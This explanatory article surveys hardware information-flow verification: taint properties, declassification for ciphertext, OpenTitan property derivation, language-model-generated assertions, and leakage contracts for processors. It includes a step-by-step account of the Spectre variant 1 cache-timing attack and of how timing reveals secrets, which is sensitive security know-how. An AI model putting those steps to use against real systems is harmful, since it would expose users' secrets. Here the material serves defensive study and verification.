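The requirement was easy to write as a property, with the key as the source and the firmware's view of the controller as the destination, but the proof was beyond the tool's capacity. Subramanyan and Arora therefore chose a signal B on the path between the two and checked separately whether the key can reach B and whether B can reach the firmware. If either is impossible, the key cannot reach the firmware through B, though the engineer still has to check any route that avoids B. If both are possible, the result is inconclusive, because the key may reach B only at times when B cannot reach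 the firmware.

They also had to tell the tool to ignore paths through the encryption logic, where the key legitimately influences the result. The proof therefore doesn't cover anything that leaves the engine along those paths. It also doesn't restrict what the firmware may decrypt with the key, since the requirement concerns only reading the key.

### Separation of user and supervisor firmware

The controller's firmware runs in either user mode or the more privileged supervisor mode. A memory management unit (MMU) translates the addresses firmware uses and checks whether each access is allowed. Once supervisor firmware has configured the MMU, user firmware should have no direct access to privileged memory or devices.

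This requirement took more knowledge of the design to specify because no single signal represents "breaking the separation". Subramanyan and Arora identified the hardware locations through which user firmware could break the separation and wrote a separate property with each location as the taint's destination. The taint also had to start from a user instruction. The design had no convenient signal for that condition, so they added bookkeeping logic to the processor's pipeline to provide one.

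To obtain proofs, they started the model in a state where the MMU was already properly configured, replaced some processor blocks with simpler models, and reduced the number of MMU entries. Each step limits the result:

- The proof doesn't show that the firmware configures the MMU correctly at startup.
- It says nothing about a location missing from the list of destinations.
- A fault that appears only with the full number of entries could escape, unless someone shows separately that the smaller MMU behaves like the real one.

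Simplifying a block causes no such gap if the model allows everything the real block can do, because a proof for the model then also holds for the block.

### Access control on the on-chip network

The third requirement was that other blocks, including any controlled by software on the main processor, must not write to the security controller's internal registers. The source was the untrusted network interface, and the destinations were those registers.

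This property was also easy to write, but the tool could produce two kinds of counterexample. An incoming transaction could write to a register directly, or it could influence a value that the controller's own processor later writes there. The second kind includes ordinary behaviour, since a controller that accepts requests will often act on their contents. Subramanyan and Arora excluded the second kind by disconnecting the processor's interface from the model, and then obtained full proofs.

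The proofs rule out direct writes by other blocks, but not a message that exploits a firmware error to make the controller's processor write a harmful value. Subramanyan and Arora describe the result as covering "a significant subset of attacks", which is fair.

Checking the excluded attacks means analysing firmware. Subramanyan, Malik and colleagues later did this for a security-related block in a forthcoming phone and tablet chip, in *Verifying Information Flow Properties of Firmware using Symbolic Execution*. Their tool uses a form of self-composition, following every path through the code with two copies of the firmware's state. It found a bug that simulation and manual code review had missed. The tool could handle firmware of up to about a thousand instructions, but this block's firmware had tens of thousands. With limited time, they examined only functions that exchange messages with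 untrusted blocks. They also left out side channels such as timing.

Firmware remains difficult to verify. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (2026) applied six program analysers to production firmware from Intel's Trust Domain Extensions and reported obstacles such as the firmware's dependence on hardware and its specialised coding idioms.

### Two bugs in a design that had passed its tests

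The controller had already passed simulation tests and manual reviews, so Subramanyan and Arora expected to prove its security properties without finding bugs. Instead, they found two logic bugs and demonstrated an exploit for each before the chip went into production.

The first bug exposed the CKey. A particular sequence of transactions made the encryption engine treat the key as deleted from a temporary register while the firmware could still read it there. The second bug let user firmware write to the MMU's registers, which control that firmware's access rights. It occurred when two store instructions ran in succession and the later one wrote to an unaligned address, one that doesn't fall on a word boundary.

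Triggering either bug took a sequence of seemingly unrelated operations. An engineer would have had to suspect the temporary register to catch the first bug with an ordinary assertion. The taint property specified only the key and the place it must not reach, and the tool searched for the sequence. The proofs were narrower than the original requirements, but the search still found bugs that other methods had missed.

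### Security path verification

Vendors of commercial tools call this kind of check security path verification. STMicroelectronics needed such a check for a set-top-box chip, which holds the keys that decrypt satellite and cable television. *Checking security path with formal verification tool*, by Dushina, Shah and colleagues, describes a simplified version of the chip. Three interfaces, A, B and C, can write keys to a key store, but only A can read them back, and only when a separate block of rules allows it. The company had to show that no key in the store reaches B or C, and that none reaches A without permission. After surveying the methods on the market, it asked its tool supplier, Cadence, for a solution.

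The engineers explored three approaches:

1. They let the key store output an arbitrary fixed value, prevented every other input from carrying that value, and asserted that it never appears at the forbidden interface.
2. They compared two copies of the design that differ only in the key store's output, which is self-composition.
3. They marked the key with X, the symbol that hardware tools use for an unknown value, and asserted that X never reaches the interface.

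For the chip, the team chose the first approach, examining the legal data flows and excluding them one by one. This gave them more confidence than using two copies, which was simpler to set up. Proofs took between 5 and 30 minutes. The team found at least one leak, in which a key that had been written to the key store stayed on the data bus and went back to the requesting interface with the acknowledgement.

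Hanna (2013), in *Jasper case study on formally verifying secure on-chip datapaths*, points out a serious weakness of the fixed-value method. If the design inverts the key or splits it into pieces, the original value never appears at the output and the assertion passes. The STMicroelectronics proofs therefore cover only keys that travel unchanged, a weaker guarantee than the security on all paths that Dushina and colleagues claim.

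Hanna worked for Jasper Design Automation, which was promoting its own tool, JasperGold Security Path Verification (SPV). With it, an engineer writes the requirement as a single command:

`assert -no_path -from A -to B`

The command works even if the data changes form on the way. *Security data path verification* (Purri, Campos and colleagues, 2016), a patent assigned to Jasper, describes a way to implement the command with self-composition, in which a signal counts as tainted when its value differs between two copies of the circuit. The tool duplicates only the part of the circuit that is both downstream of the source and upstream of the destination, because no other signals matter.

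Jasper's launch announcement, published by EEJournal (2013), advertised requirements that are "not expressible in standard SystemVerilog Assertions", the usual assertion language for chips. The claim is still on the product page for Cadence's *Jasper SPV App*. It is correct for assertions about a single copy of the design, because noninterference compares one run with another. But the second approach of Dushina and colleagues uses an ordinary assertion on a doubled design, and the method in Jasper's patent does much the same. The command's advantage is that the tool builds and maintains the doubled design for the engineer.

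### Path conditions and black boxes

Few real requirements forbid every flow between two points. In Hanna's example, a read-only memory (ROM) holds encryption keys alongside other data, so the main processor may read some of its contents. A simplified form of his check is:

`check_spv -create -from rom_data -from_precond {rom_addr == KEY}`
`          -to cpu_data -to_precond cpu_request`

The first precondition starts taint only when the ROM is delivering a key. The second counts an arrival at the processor only while the processor is requesting data. Other options restrict the search to paths that pass through a given signal, or to paths that avoid it. Each condition removes irrelevant reports but narrows the claim. For example, the check above ignores a key that appears on the processor's data input when the processor is not requesting data.

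In Hanna's small example design, the check found a leak. The processor tried to write to the ROM, which is not allowed, and received an error response. The data lines of that response still carried part of a key from the previous read.

Engineers at Analog Devices found nearly the same fault in a chip they were developing. Thykkoottathil and Ranganath report in *Making Security Verification "SECURE"* that a secondary processor could obtain secret ROM data by making a request immediately after an authorised read. The request failed with an error, but the old data was still on the bus. Simulation had not revealed the path. The team fixed the fault by clearing the data after each authorised access. This leak, the one at STMicroelectronics and Intel's CKey bug all occurred because secret data remained accessible after the operation that needed it.

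The Analog Devices team took one week to set up SPV and write the first assertion, compared with six weeks to get the first simulation test running. But some proofs ran for three days, and the engineers had to restrict address ranges and replace whole processors with simpler models to reduce the run time.

Engineers often simplify a design by turning a block into a black box, which removes its contents and lets its outputs take any value. In a secrecy check, this can hide a leak because taint that enters the box never comes out. Purri and colleagues instead replace the contents with a model in which data from any input can reach any output after a specified range of delays. This keeps possible leaks visible but may report paths that the real block doesn't allow. Assumptions about the chip's surroundings involve a similar choice. According to Hanna, a proof without these assumptions is much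 stronger, but any path the tool reports may be impossible in normal operation, and an engineer has to decide whether it is a real leak.

### Why ciphertext needs an exemption

Hanna's check also needs an exception for encryption. He uses the `stopat` command to disconnect the logic that drives the encryption engine's output, so the tool ignores every path through that logic. This exception is a form of declassification. Without it, the check would fail for every useful engine, however well designed.

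The ciphertext contains information about the key. An attacker with unlimited computing power who knew a few messages and their ciphertexts could try every key and would usually find the right one. The exemption is justified only because this search is infeasible and cryptographers know of no practical shortcut for a strong cipher. The definition of noninterference doesn't include computing effort, so the engineer has to add that assumption from outside the model.

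*Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (Tan, Biernacki and colleagues, 2023) states such assumptions explicitly. The team used SPV to check a small hardware unit that decrypts its inputs, computes with them and encrypts the result before releasing it. Their guarantee covers timing as well as output values, for every program that uses the unit. It assumes a strong cipher, a properly working random number generator, and a safe key exchange between the user and the unit.

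Each encrypted value in this design includes 64 fresh random bits, so encrypting the same number twice gives different ciphertexts. But the test designs generated these bits with a linear-feedback shift register, a simple circuit whose future output an observer can predict from enough of its past output. The information flow proofs still succeeded because the exemption applies regardless of the ciphertext's quality. Tan and colleagues therefore leave the choice of generator and the correctness of the encryption circuit to separate checks.

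Failures of this assumption have exposed real keys. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the software that manages the server. *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues) explains that the encryption is deterministic for each physical memory address, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore tell when a value changes or returns without breaking the cipher. *CIPHERLEAKS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes using this to attack the OpenSSL library's implementations of RSA and ECDSA, even though their timing did not depend on the key. *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels* (Peters, Alich and colleagues, 2026) reports that countermeasures have so far been narrow and have not addressed the root cause.

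### When the exemption is too wide

Even with a strong cipher, an exemption can release more than finished ciphertext. AES with a 128-bit key processes data in ten rounds, and a compact engine reuses one register for the result of every round. An attacker can recover secrets much more easily from a partly encrypted value than from the final one. Tan and colleagues therefore exempt the engine's output only in the last round:

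`if round = 10: replace the ciphertext with a free variable`
`otherwise:     keep the real value`

The free variable can take any value but has no connection to the secret, so using it removes only the flow through finished ciphertext. To test the method, the researchers built a faulty engine that exposed the register in every round, and SPV found the leak in 109 seconds. If they had exempted the register in every round, SPV would have reported the faulty engine as secure.

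*Designing Secure Cryptographic Accelerators with Information Flow Enforcement* (Jiang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) makes the same choice with security labels. In its AES design, a statement after the last round changes the ciphertext's label to public, and the checker still rejects any attempt to output an intermediate result. The design also restricts who may declassify. An ordinary user who encrypts a message with the system's master key cannot release the result, because only the supervisor has the authority to do so. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that every exemption weakens the guarantee. However, any remaining leak must pass through one of a few marked places, which a person can review much more easily than the whole design.

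A reviewer also has to consider how data reaches the marked place. In *Spectre Declassified*, Shivakumar, Barnes and colleagues recovered AES keys from software by making the processor read a declassified location before encryption was complete. *KingsGuard* (2026) describes a related risk for programs that run in a protected area of memory. Such a program normally copies an encrypted message to an outgoing buffer, but an attacker who diverts its execution can make it copy the session key there instead. Exempting the whole buffer would let either one out. The *KingsGuard* hardware therefore keeps a running hash (a short fingerprint) of the program's branches and calls, and releases the data only if the hash matches that of an authorised path.

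The definition of declassification can itself be too permissive. Classic definitions compare only runs that release the same declassified values. *ProSpeCT* (2023) shows the problem with a program that holds a secret m and releases f(m), where f is easy to compute, infeasible to reverse, and gives a different output for every input. Releasing f(m) should not give an attacker m. But two runs with the same f(m) must also have the same m, so these definitions never compare runs with different secrets, and they would accept the program even if it later leaked m itself. The free variable used by Tan and colleagues avoids this problem because it can have the same value in both runs while the secrets differ, so a leak elsewhere still shows up as a difference in the output.

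## Deciding what to check in the OpenTitan root of trust

Subramanyan and Arora knew from the start that Intel's CKey had to stay secret, and their main difficulty was proving that it did. On many chips, engineers first have to work out which values need protection, from whom, and where those values may go. Manufacturers rarely publish this work, but OpenTitan's designers publish the circuit, its documentation and its security model, so outsiders can follow how a general security goal becomes a property that a tool can check.

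OpenTitan is a root of trust, a chip or part of a chip that the rest of a computer relies on for secure boot and attestation. In secure boot, code in permanent memory checks the signature on the first changeable piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next. In attestation, the root of trust signs a record of the firmware it has loaded, so a remote computer can verify it. As MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mjolnir*, flaws in the boot code or the circuit persist in every device because nobody can change either after fabrication. OpenTitan already ships in Chromebooks.

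OpenTitan's *Security* outlines a security model that covers secure boot, attestation, firmware updates and changes of ownership, among other things. Several groups have used the public material to decide for themselves what matters. *Pentimento* (2023), a paper about data that lingers in programmable chips, lists twenty security-critical assets in OpenTitan, meaning things that need protection from an attacker. They include keys spread across the design and signals that carry sensitive data to and from security blocks. In a university project, *Formally Verifying Security Properties*, a team selected eight security goals and fully verified five on a model of the system. The team partially verified two more but did not verify the last, partly because the documentation lacked the necessary detail.

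### One key, from threat to property

*Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust* (Meza, Restuccia and colleagues, 2023) describes how to derive information-flow properties for this chip. Its five authors include Ryan Kastner of UC San Diego, Dominic Rizzo of OpenTitan and Jason Oberg of Cycuity, which makes Radix, the tool they used, so the study is not an independent test of the chip or the tool. According to IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025), the team concentrated on the controller for the one-time programmable (OTP) memory, which holds data for secure boot and attestation.

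Rizzo and Oberg use one key in this controller, `RndCnstKey`, as their example in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust*. Meza and Kastner (2023) describe it as a constant built into the circuit in *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification*. The key encrypts other secrets in the OTP memory, including the device's root secret and the tokens that unlock special modes, so an attacker who learned it could decrypt them.

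Rizzo and Oberg state the requirement in one sentence: "RndCnstKey should not be read on the OTP outputs". They then identify the asset, the security objective (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and the boundary that the asset must not cross. From these three items, the software that Meza and Kastner describe generates a property of this form:

`assert iflow( RndCnstKey =/=> {signals outside the security boundary} )`

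| Step | Choice for this key | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An attacker obtains the key and decrypts stored secrets | a person |
| Asset, which becomes the source | `RndCnstKey` | a person |
| Objective | confidentiality | a person |
| Boundary, which determines the sinks | the controller's outputs | a person |
| Condition | none, so the rule always applies | a person |
| Property | the assertion above | software |
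| Check | simulation with taint tracking | software, using tests that a person selects |
| Verdict on each reported flow | intended or a flaw | a person |

Some of these choices require detailed knowledge of the design. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* explains that the controller copies some of the OTP memory's contents into registers after power-up so that other hardware can read them at once. A property that lists only the memory as its source would miss those copies. `RndCnstKey` has the same value in every run of a given chip, but noninterference compares runs with different secrets, so the engineer has to tell the tool to treat the constant as if it could vary.

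The property also covers only digital signals. OpenTitan's engineers check defences against power measurement separately. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan's pre-silicon security simulation and verification*, one reason is that these defences rely on redundant logic, which design software tends to remove to save area.

### What the check found

Radix simulated the design together with its taint logic, so the results cover only the runs the engineers chose. Rizzo and Oberg report that the key never reached the controller's outputs in unscrambled form. However, intermediate values of the key appeared at the output of the scrambler, the block inside the controller that encrypts and decrypts data. They considered the risk low because the controller still protected these values at its boundary. OpenTitan changed the design as a precaution.

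Under noninterference, the requirement failed. Meza and Kastner ran one of OpenTitan's basic tests with `RndCnstKey` as the source and examined the controller's 19 outputs:

- Six outputs have no path from the key, so the key cannot influence them.
- Two outputs have a path, but in this test the taint stopped 26 steps away from them.
- Eleven outputs became tainted, including one that carries an unlock token.

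Much of this flow is presumably intended. If the controller decrypts a stored token with `RndCnstKey` and passes it on, the output depends on the key. Rizzo and Oberg's one-sentence requirement doesn't settle this case, because "read" could mean that the key itself appears or that anything dependent on it does. An engineer has to choose between these meanings, and can then record the permitted flows as declassification. *Automating Hardware Security Property Generation* (Kastner, Restuccia and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule language in which the word `ignoring` marks such exceptions.

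The two outputs that stayed free of taint also need more work, because another test might activate their paths.

### Properties from a catalogue of weaknesses

Engineers can draw on the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) rather than think of every threat themselves. The CWE is a public catalogue of recurring software and hardware flaws, published by MITRE, an American research organisation. Kastner and colleagues describe a six-step process in which engineers create a threat model, identify assets, select relevant CWE entries, define requirements, write properties and check them. They say that turning the entries into properties is largely manual and that writing properties is the bottleneck of the process.

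They illustrate the process with Aker, a system that controls which blocks on a chip may communicate, under rules set by a root of trust. They identified 17 relevant CWE entries, many of which concern registers that a design fails to set or clear properly. One danger is that a block gets a message through during a reset, so they wrote this template:

`signal_from_M when (ARESETN == 0) =/=> signal_to_S`

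M is a block that makes requests, and S is a block that answers them. The condition after `when` works like Hanna's preconditions and starts taint only during a reset. Software replaces the placeholders with actual signal names.

*AKER* (2021) lists eighteen templates, eleven for information flow and seven for ordinary assertions. Inserting different signals into these templates produced 316 properties, 164 of them about information flow. The properties are therefore less varied than the total suggests. Templates save a lot of writing and prevent careless mistakes, but they produce no property for a type of leak that no template covers.

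Many CWE entries are also too general to apply without knowing the design. In *CWEEP*, Kwan and Tan (2026) examined 32 hardware entries that come with code examples and judged that a program searching for suspicious code patterns could detect 18 of them without information about the particular design, but not the other 14. For example, CWE-1209 concerns reserved register bits that a designer forgot to disable, and the code alone usually doesn't show which bits the designer meant to reserve.

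### Properties that nobody wrote

In *Hardware Security Coverage*, Kastner, Oberg and colleagues (2021) ask, "How do you know your properties are complete?" A proof covers only the properties someone wrote, and nothing in the circuit shows which ones are missing.

Checks of correct results are easier to complete because engineers often have a reference model, a usually simpler program that computes what the chip should compute. They can run the same instructions on a processor and its model and compare the results. Any difference points to a possible bug, even one that nobody anticipated. Rogers, Shakeel and colleagues (2024) note in *Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* that many hardware fuzzers, which test a design with large numbers of generated inputs, use this method and so avoid much of the work of writing properties.

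A reference model helps much less with secrecy. Two processors can compute identical results while one of them leaves a key on a bus. To expose the leak, engineers would have to write into the model everything that each observer is allowed to see at each moment.

Rogers and colleagues wrote security properties by hand for four chip designs with known bugs, and found the work difficult even with a description of the bug. One description, from the hardware hacking competition Hack@DAC, reads "Some of the register lock registers are not locked by register locks". They warn that two people may write different properties from the same description. When engineers specify secure behaviour without a known bug to find, a property that never fails may be correct or may test the wrong thing. Rogers and colleagues say deciding when to stop takes judgement, practice and more than one reviewer.

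Gaps can also appear between blocks even when each block satisfies its own properties. Kastner and colleagues describe the confused deputy problem, in which a block without access to a resource reaches it through an intermediary that has access. No block breaks its own access rules, so an engineer needs a property that covers the whole chip to catch the flow.

Researchers have proposed coverage measures to help find such gaps. For the OTP controller, Meza and Kastner built a graph of 11,579 signals and 32,084 possible direct flows between them. They then measured the share of paths from an asset to an output that a test activated, how close the taint came to the output, and how many bits the taint reached. These measures show where tests are weak, such as at the two outputs the taint did not reach. They don't reveal a missing asset, because every measurement starts from an asset someone has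 already listed.

*Isadora* (2021) describes a tool that starts from the design's behaviour instead. It simulates the design with taint tracking and records which information flows occur and under what conditions. It produced hundreds of properties for each of two designs. The researchers sampled ten properties for Aker's access-control block, and all ten matched behaviour that CWE entries call for. This method can uncover flows that no engineer had considered, but it records what the design does, including its mistakes, so a person still has to decide which flows the design should allow.

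Recent findings suggest that OpenTitan's existing checks miss some security flaws. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents based on language models to search the top level of OpenTitan's RTL for flaws. The agents reported five, each with a test that reproduced it, and OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed that all five were previously unknown and relevant to security. The researchers withheld the details until the maintainers could fix the flaws, so it isn't clear whether checking information-flow properties would have found them.

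The same work shows how much experts can disagree about what belongs on the list. Maintainers of Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips, used the same written definition to judge whether reported flaws in its firmware were relevant to security. On 56 reports that more than one reviewer assessed, pairs of reviewers agreed 51% of the time, no better than chance by the statistic that MacDonald and colleagues used. One reviewer rejected 15 of the reports and another rejected 32, largely because the second cared more about whether an attacker could exploit a flaw by itself and less about missing safeguards. Engineers who write properties face the same choice when they decide whether a safeguard is required.

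### Properties written by language models

Several groups now use language models to write properties, mostly as SystemVerilog assertions. *CHARGE* (2026) describes a method that guides a model with CWE entries instead of a specification. The model first identifies the assets in a design, then states how they should behave. On one competition chip, the verification tool JasperGold could use 89% of the resulting assertions as written. That figure measures only whether the assertions had valid syntax and named real signals, and an assertion that meets both conditions can still state a useless requirement.

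A better measure is how many bugs the assertions find. In *CHARGE*, they detected 27 of 42 known bugs and one previously unreported bug. They also corrected three human-written properties. The method has practical value, but it missed more than a third of the known bugs.

In *Assertain*, Tarek, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system on eleven designs and report that it outperformed GPT-5 by about 61% in generating correct assertions. The figure doesn't show what share of either system's assertions was correct. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) lists common errors in generated assertions, including the wrong clock, the wrong signals and incorrect reset behaviour, so its team checked the syntax and meaning of every generated assertion before using it.

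These results mostly concern an easier task than specifying secrecy. SystemVerilog assertions normally describe single traces, and Rogers and colleagues note that their assertions would not suit taint-tracking tools, which use separate languages for information flow. An ordinary assertion can still prevent a leak, for example by requiring a key register to be zero after a reset. But a high score on such assertions is only weak evidence that a model can choose the right source, sinks and exceptions for a noninterference property.

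MacDonald and colleagues' agents search for flaws directly, without first writing formal properties, but they still depend on human decisions about security. Each agent receives a threat model of up to 90 lines that lists the project's assets and trust boundaries. Using one language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents reported 24 flaws in Caliptra's runtime firmware, and maintainers confirmed all of them. When the agents had no threat model, maintainers confirmed 76% of the reported flaws.

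The agents also missed at least half of the 34 known bugs in a test on Caliptra's core firmware, finding 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Among the bugs that maintainers had fixed without a public security notice, those that both models missed mainly involved either requirements in outside standards or rules that must hold across resets. An agent that reads one source file at a time can easily overlook these.

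### Use in industry

Most chip manufacturers have dedicated security verification teams, according to Kastner and colleagues, two of whom worked at Intel. They describe this work as a best-effort mix of formal methods, simulation and manual code review, often with little record of how the reviewers proceeded. Fan and colleagues say that taint tracking is widely used in both research and industrial security testing. Standards are still developing, and *The Quest to Build Trust Earlier in Digital Design* (2024) mentions an Accellera standard for security annotations and an IEEE working group. It also says that hardware designers still have a narrower range of security tools than software designers.

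Much of the public information about specific products comes from companies that sell the tools. In 2021, Electronic Design's *Security Anchored in Hardware* advertised a report on how Tortuga Logic, which then sold Radix, had checked access to keys in the CryptoManager RT-600, a commercial root of trust. Arteris (2026), which now sells Radix, announced in July that Arm would extend its use of the tool from selected processor designs to more next-generation processors. According to Arteris, Arm's engineers start with risk assessments that identify critical assets, and they reuse properties from one processor to the next.

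The announcement includes a supportive statement from Arm's head of product security, but not the number of properties or any flaw that the tool found. Rogers and colleagues found that a property written for one version of a design may not apply when reused on a later one, because timing and signal names can change even when the intended behaviour stays the same.

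## Processors that leak through timing and speculative execution

The engineers who checked OpenTitan's memory controller knew which key they had to protect. A general-purpose processor runs programs its designers never see, and any value in those programs may be secret. The designers can't list the secrets, so a useful security requirement has to state what the processor may reveal about any data it handles. Until recently, processor specifications contained no such requirement.

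A processor's specification is its instruction set architecture (ISA), such as x86, Arm or RISC-V. The ISA defines the architectural state, which is the registers and memory that a program can use, and how each instruction changes it. Designers may add other storage, such as caches and predictors, to make the chip faster. This microarchitectural state doesn't appear in the ISA, and programs can't read it directly.

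### Caches, timing and speculation

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data in fixed-size blocks called cache lines. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, notes that a load takes a few cycles if the data is in the cache, but may take hundreds if it has to come from main memory. An attacker who can measure this difference learns something about the addresses that a program used. One of Reineke's examples has two lines:

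`unused = Mem[secret]`
`return Mem[input]`

The result of this program doesn't depend on the secret. But if the cache starts empty, the second load is fast exactly when `input` lies in the same cache line as `secret`. The attacker can try different inputs and time each run. With 32-byte lines, the lowest five bits of an address give only the position within a line, so the attacker can recover all of the secret except those bits.

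Other parts of a processor cause smaller timing differences. Some multipliers finish early when an operand is zero, and on most simple pipelined processors a branch takes a few cycles longer in one direction than the other.

When a processor reaches a branch whose condition depends on data that hasn't arrived yet, it predicts the outcome and continues along the predicted path instead of waiting. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and restores the registers and memory. But according to *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020), it restores the caches and other buffers only partly or not at all.

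### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that use this leftover state to read secrets. Guarnieri and colleagues illustrate the first variant of Spectre with this code:

`if (y < size_A)`
`    x = A[y]`
`    temp = temp & B[x * 64]`

The check on the first line should prevent the program from reading beyond the end of the array A. The attack gets around it as follows:

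1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of y, so that the processor learns to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then supplies a y beyond the end of A, chosen so that `A[y]` is a secret byte elsewhere in memory. While the processor waits for `size_A`, it predicts success and loads the secret byte into x.
3. Still speculating, the processor loads `B[x * 64]`. On a chip with 64-byte cache lines, each value of x selects a different line of B, and the processor copies that line into the cache.
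4. The check fails. The processor discards x and `temp`, but the line of B stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a load from each line of B. The fast one reveals x.

Meltdown used a similar method to read the operating system's memory. The processor raised an exception on the forbidden read, as its ISA requires. But many Intel processors had already passed the value to later instructions, which could record it in the cache before the processor discarded them.

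### A leak that violated no written property

In both attacks, the registers and memory held the values that the ISA prescribes. Reineke defines an implementation as correct if its architectural states match the sequence that the ISA prescribes, considering only the cycles in which an instruction completes. Discarded instructions never complete, so a processor vulnerable to Spectre can satisfy this definition, and a proof of functional correctness would not have revealed the leak.

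The ISA contained no requirement about time. Designers want that freedom because it lets them build fast and slow processors for the same programs. However, a processor can use any freedom in its specification to reveal a secret. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) gives an example with interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its program and attend to a device. ISAs often let the processor choose which instruction to respond after. A processor that responded immediately only when a secret bit was 1 would comply with the ISA and still leak the bit.

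Programmers of cryptographic software had an informal substitute for the missing requirement, called constant-time programming. Constant-time code doesn't branch on secrets, use them in memory addresses, or pass them to instructions whose duration depends on their operands. These rules protect a secret only if the processor leaks nothing beyond the program's control flow, its memory addresses and the operands of those instructions, and Spectre showed that modern processors leak more.

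Programmers could misjudge the hardware even without speculative execution. Lau and colleagues mention HACL*, a formally verified cryptographic library whose proofs assume that integer multiplication takes constant time, although it doesn't on some Arm and i386 processors.

Better hardware alone can't prevent timing leaks. Reineke's simplest example is a program that waits 1 second if a secret is true and 100 seconds if it is false, which leaks the secret on any reasonable processor. Programmers therefore have to share responsibility for preventing leaks, and hardware and software designers need a written agreement on who is responsible for what.

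### Leakage contracts

Guarnieri and colleagues proposed such a division, which researchers now call a leakage contract. It states, for each instruction, what its execution may reveal to an observer. Running a program according to the ISA and writing down what the contract exposes at each step gives a list of observations, the contract trace. A processor satisfies the contract under this condition:

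`for every program p and all initial states s and s′:`
`if contract(p, s) = contract(p, s′), then hardware(p, s) = hardware(p, s′)`

Here `contract(p, s)` is the contract trace of program p started in architectural state s, and `hardware(p, s)` is everything the attacker sees while the real processor runs it. If two runs have the same contract trace, the attacker must see the same thing in both. Both runs start with the same cache and predictor contents, so any difference in what the attacker sees must come from the program's data.

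Noninterference compares two runs with equal public inputs, while the contract condition compares two runs with equal contract traces. Anything the contract exposes is therefore declassified, meaning the processor may reveal it but nothing else.

The definition still needs a model of what the attacker can observe. Guarnieri and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the state of the caches, the predictors and part of the reorder buffer, which tracks unfinished instructions. Reineke describes several weaker and stronger attackers. One measures only a program's total running time, possibly over a network. Another shares the processor with the victim and times its own memory accesses. A third observes something in every cycle, such as whether an instruction completes. A proof against the third also covers total running time, because the attacker can calculate it from the completion times.

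The programmer has to write a program whose contract trace doesn't depend on the secret. If the program does this and the processor satisfies the contract, the program leaks nothing to the attacker on that processor. The programmer doesn't need to know how the caches or predictors work, and the hardware can be designed without seeing the program.

### Contracts for a load and a multiplier

The constant-time contract of Guarnieri and colleagues exposes the address of each load but not the value loaded. If an instruction loads from address 1000 + k and k is 4, the observation is `load 1004`, whatever that memory cell contains.

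Lau and colleagues use a multiplier that may skip work when either operand is zero. Their contract exposes one bit per multiplication, indicating whether at least one operand is zero. The table applies both contracts to pairs of runs.

| Instruction | Difference between the runs | Observations | Must the runs look alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| load from 1000 + k, with k = 4 | the cell contains 17 or 99 | `load 1004` in both | yes |
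| load from 1000 + k | k is 4 or 500 | `load 1004` and `load 1500` | no |
| a · b, with b = 3 | a is 5 or 9 | "no zero" in both | yes |
| a · b, with b = 3 | a is 0 or 9 | "zero" and "no zero" | no |

An ordinary cache can satisfy the load contract because it selects lines by address. As the first row shows, a cache that returned small numbers faster than large ones would violate it. In the second row, the contract permits a difference in timing, so a programmer has to keep secrets out of k.

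The multiplier's contract could also expose both operands in full. Every processor that satisfies the one-bit contract also satisfies this looser one, and hardware designers would have more freedom to add shortcuts later. But programmers could then no longer multiply secrets, whereas under the one-bit contract they can multiply any secret they know is never zero.

Reineke works through the same choice for a divider that takes one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1 and 32 cycles otherwise. A contract that exposes the whole divisor is correct but reveals more than necessary. A contract that exposes only whether the divisor is 0 or 1 is also correct, and more precise. A contract that exposes only the number being divided is wrong. Under that contract, dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 produce the same observation, but the first takes one cycle and the second takes 32.

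### Contracts for processors that speculate

The load contract above covers only instructions that the program executes. In the Spectre example, an out-of-range y makes the program skip both loads, so two runs with different secret bytes have the same contract trace. The cache still ends up in different states, so the processor violates the contract. Guarnieri and colleagues therefore let a contract also include the instructions on mispredicted paths. They compare several combinations, and three are the most useful here.

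| What the contract exposes | On which paths | Processors that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| control flow and addresses | only the correct path | simple processors without speculation |
| control flow and addresses | the correct path and mispredicted ones | speculating processors, with or without the studied defences |
| control flow, addresses and loaded values | only the correct path | speculating processors with the studied defences |

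The second contract leaves the Spectre problem to the programmer, who must ensure that even a mispredicted path never uses a secret in an address. The third protects only data that the program never loads on its correct path. That is enough for sandboxing, in which a browser, for example, confines an untrusted program to its own region of memory, but not for a cryptographic program, which has to load its key.

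Guarnieri and colleagues studied defences that delay speculative loads, or delay only the operations that depend on speculatively loaded data. Before this work, designers could say that one defence was stricter than another, but could not compare exactly what each guaranteed. The researchers proved that these defences support sandboxing without extra work by the programmer. Programs that are constant-time in the traditional sense still need further checks, or special instructions that stop speculation.

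### The safe instruction set problem

A full contract describes what every instruction reveals. The safe instruction set problem has the weaker goal of finding a set of instructions that take the same time whatever data they process. The program may use only instructions in that set.

Reineke describes two tools, ConjunCT and VeloCT, that find sets of safe instructions. VeloCT can handle complex cores such as BOOM, which most tools that prove full contracts cannot. But these sets exclude branches and memory instructions, even when a program uses them only with public data. Almost every useful program needs both, so a safe set can protect the secret part of a calculation but can't describe a whole program.

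Fan and colleagues found no leak in simulations with safe instructions. In tests that included unsafe instructions, CEGAR-T detected real leaks during its refinement phase, which is some evidence that it would have detected others.

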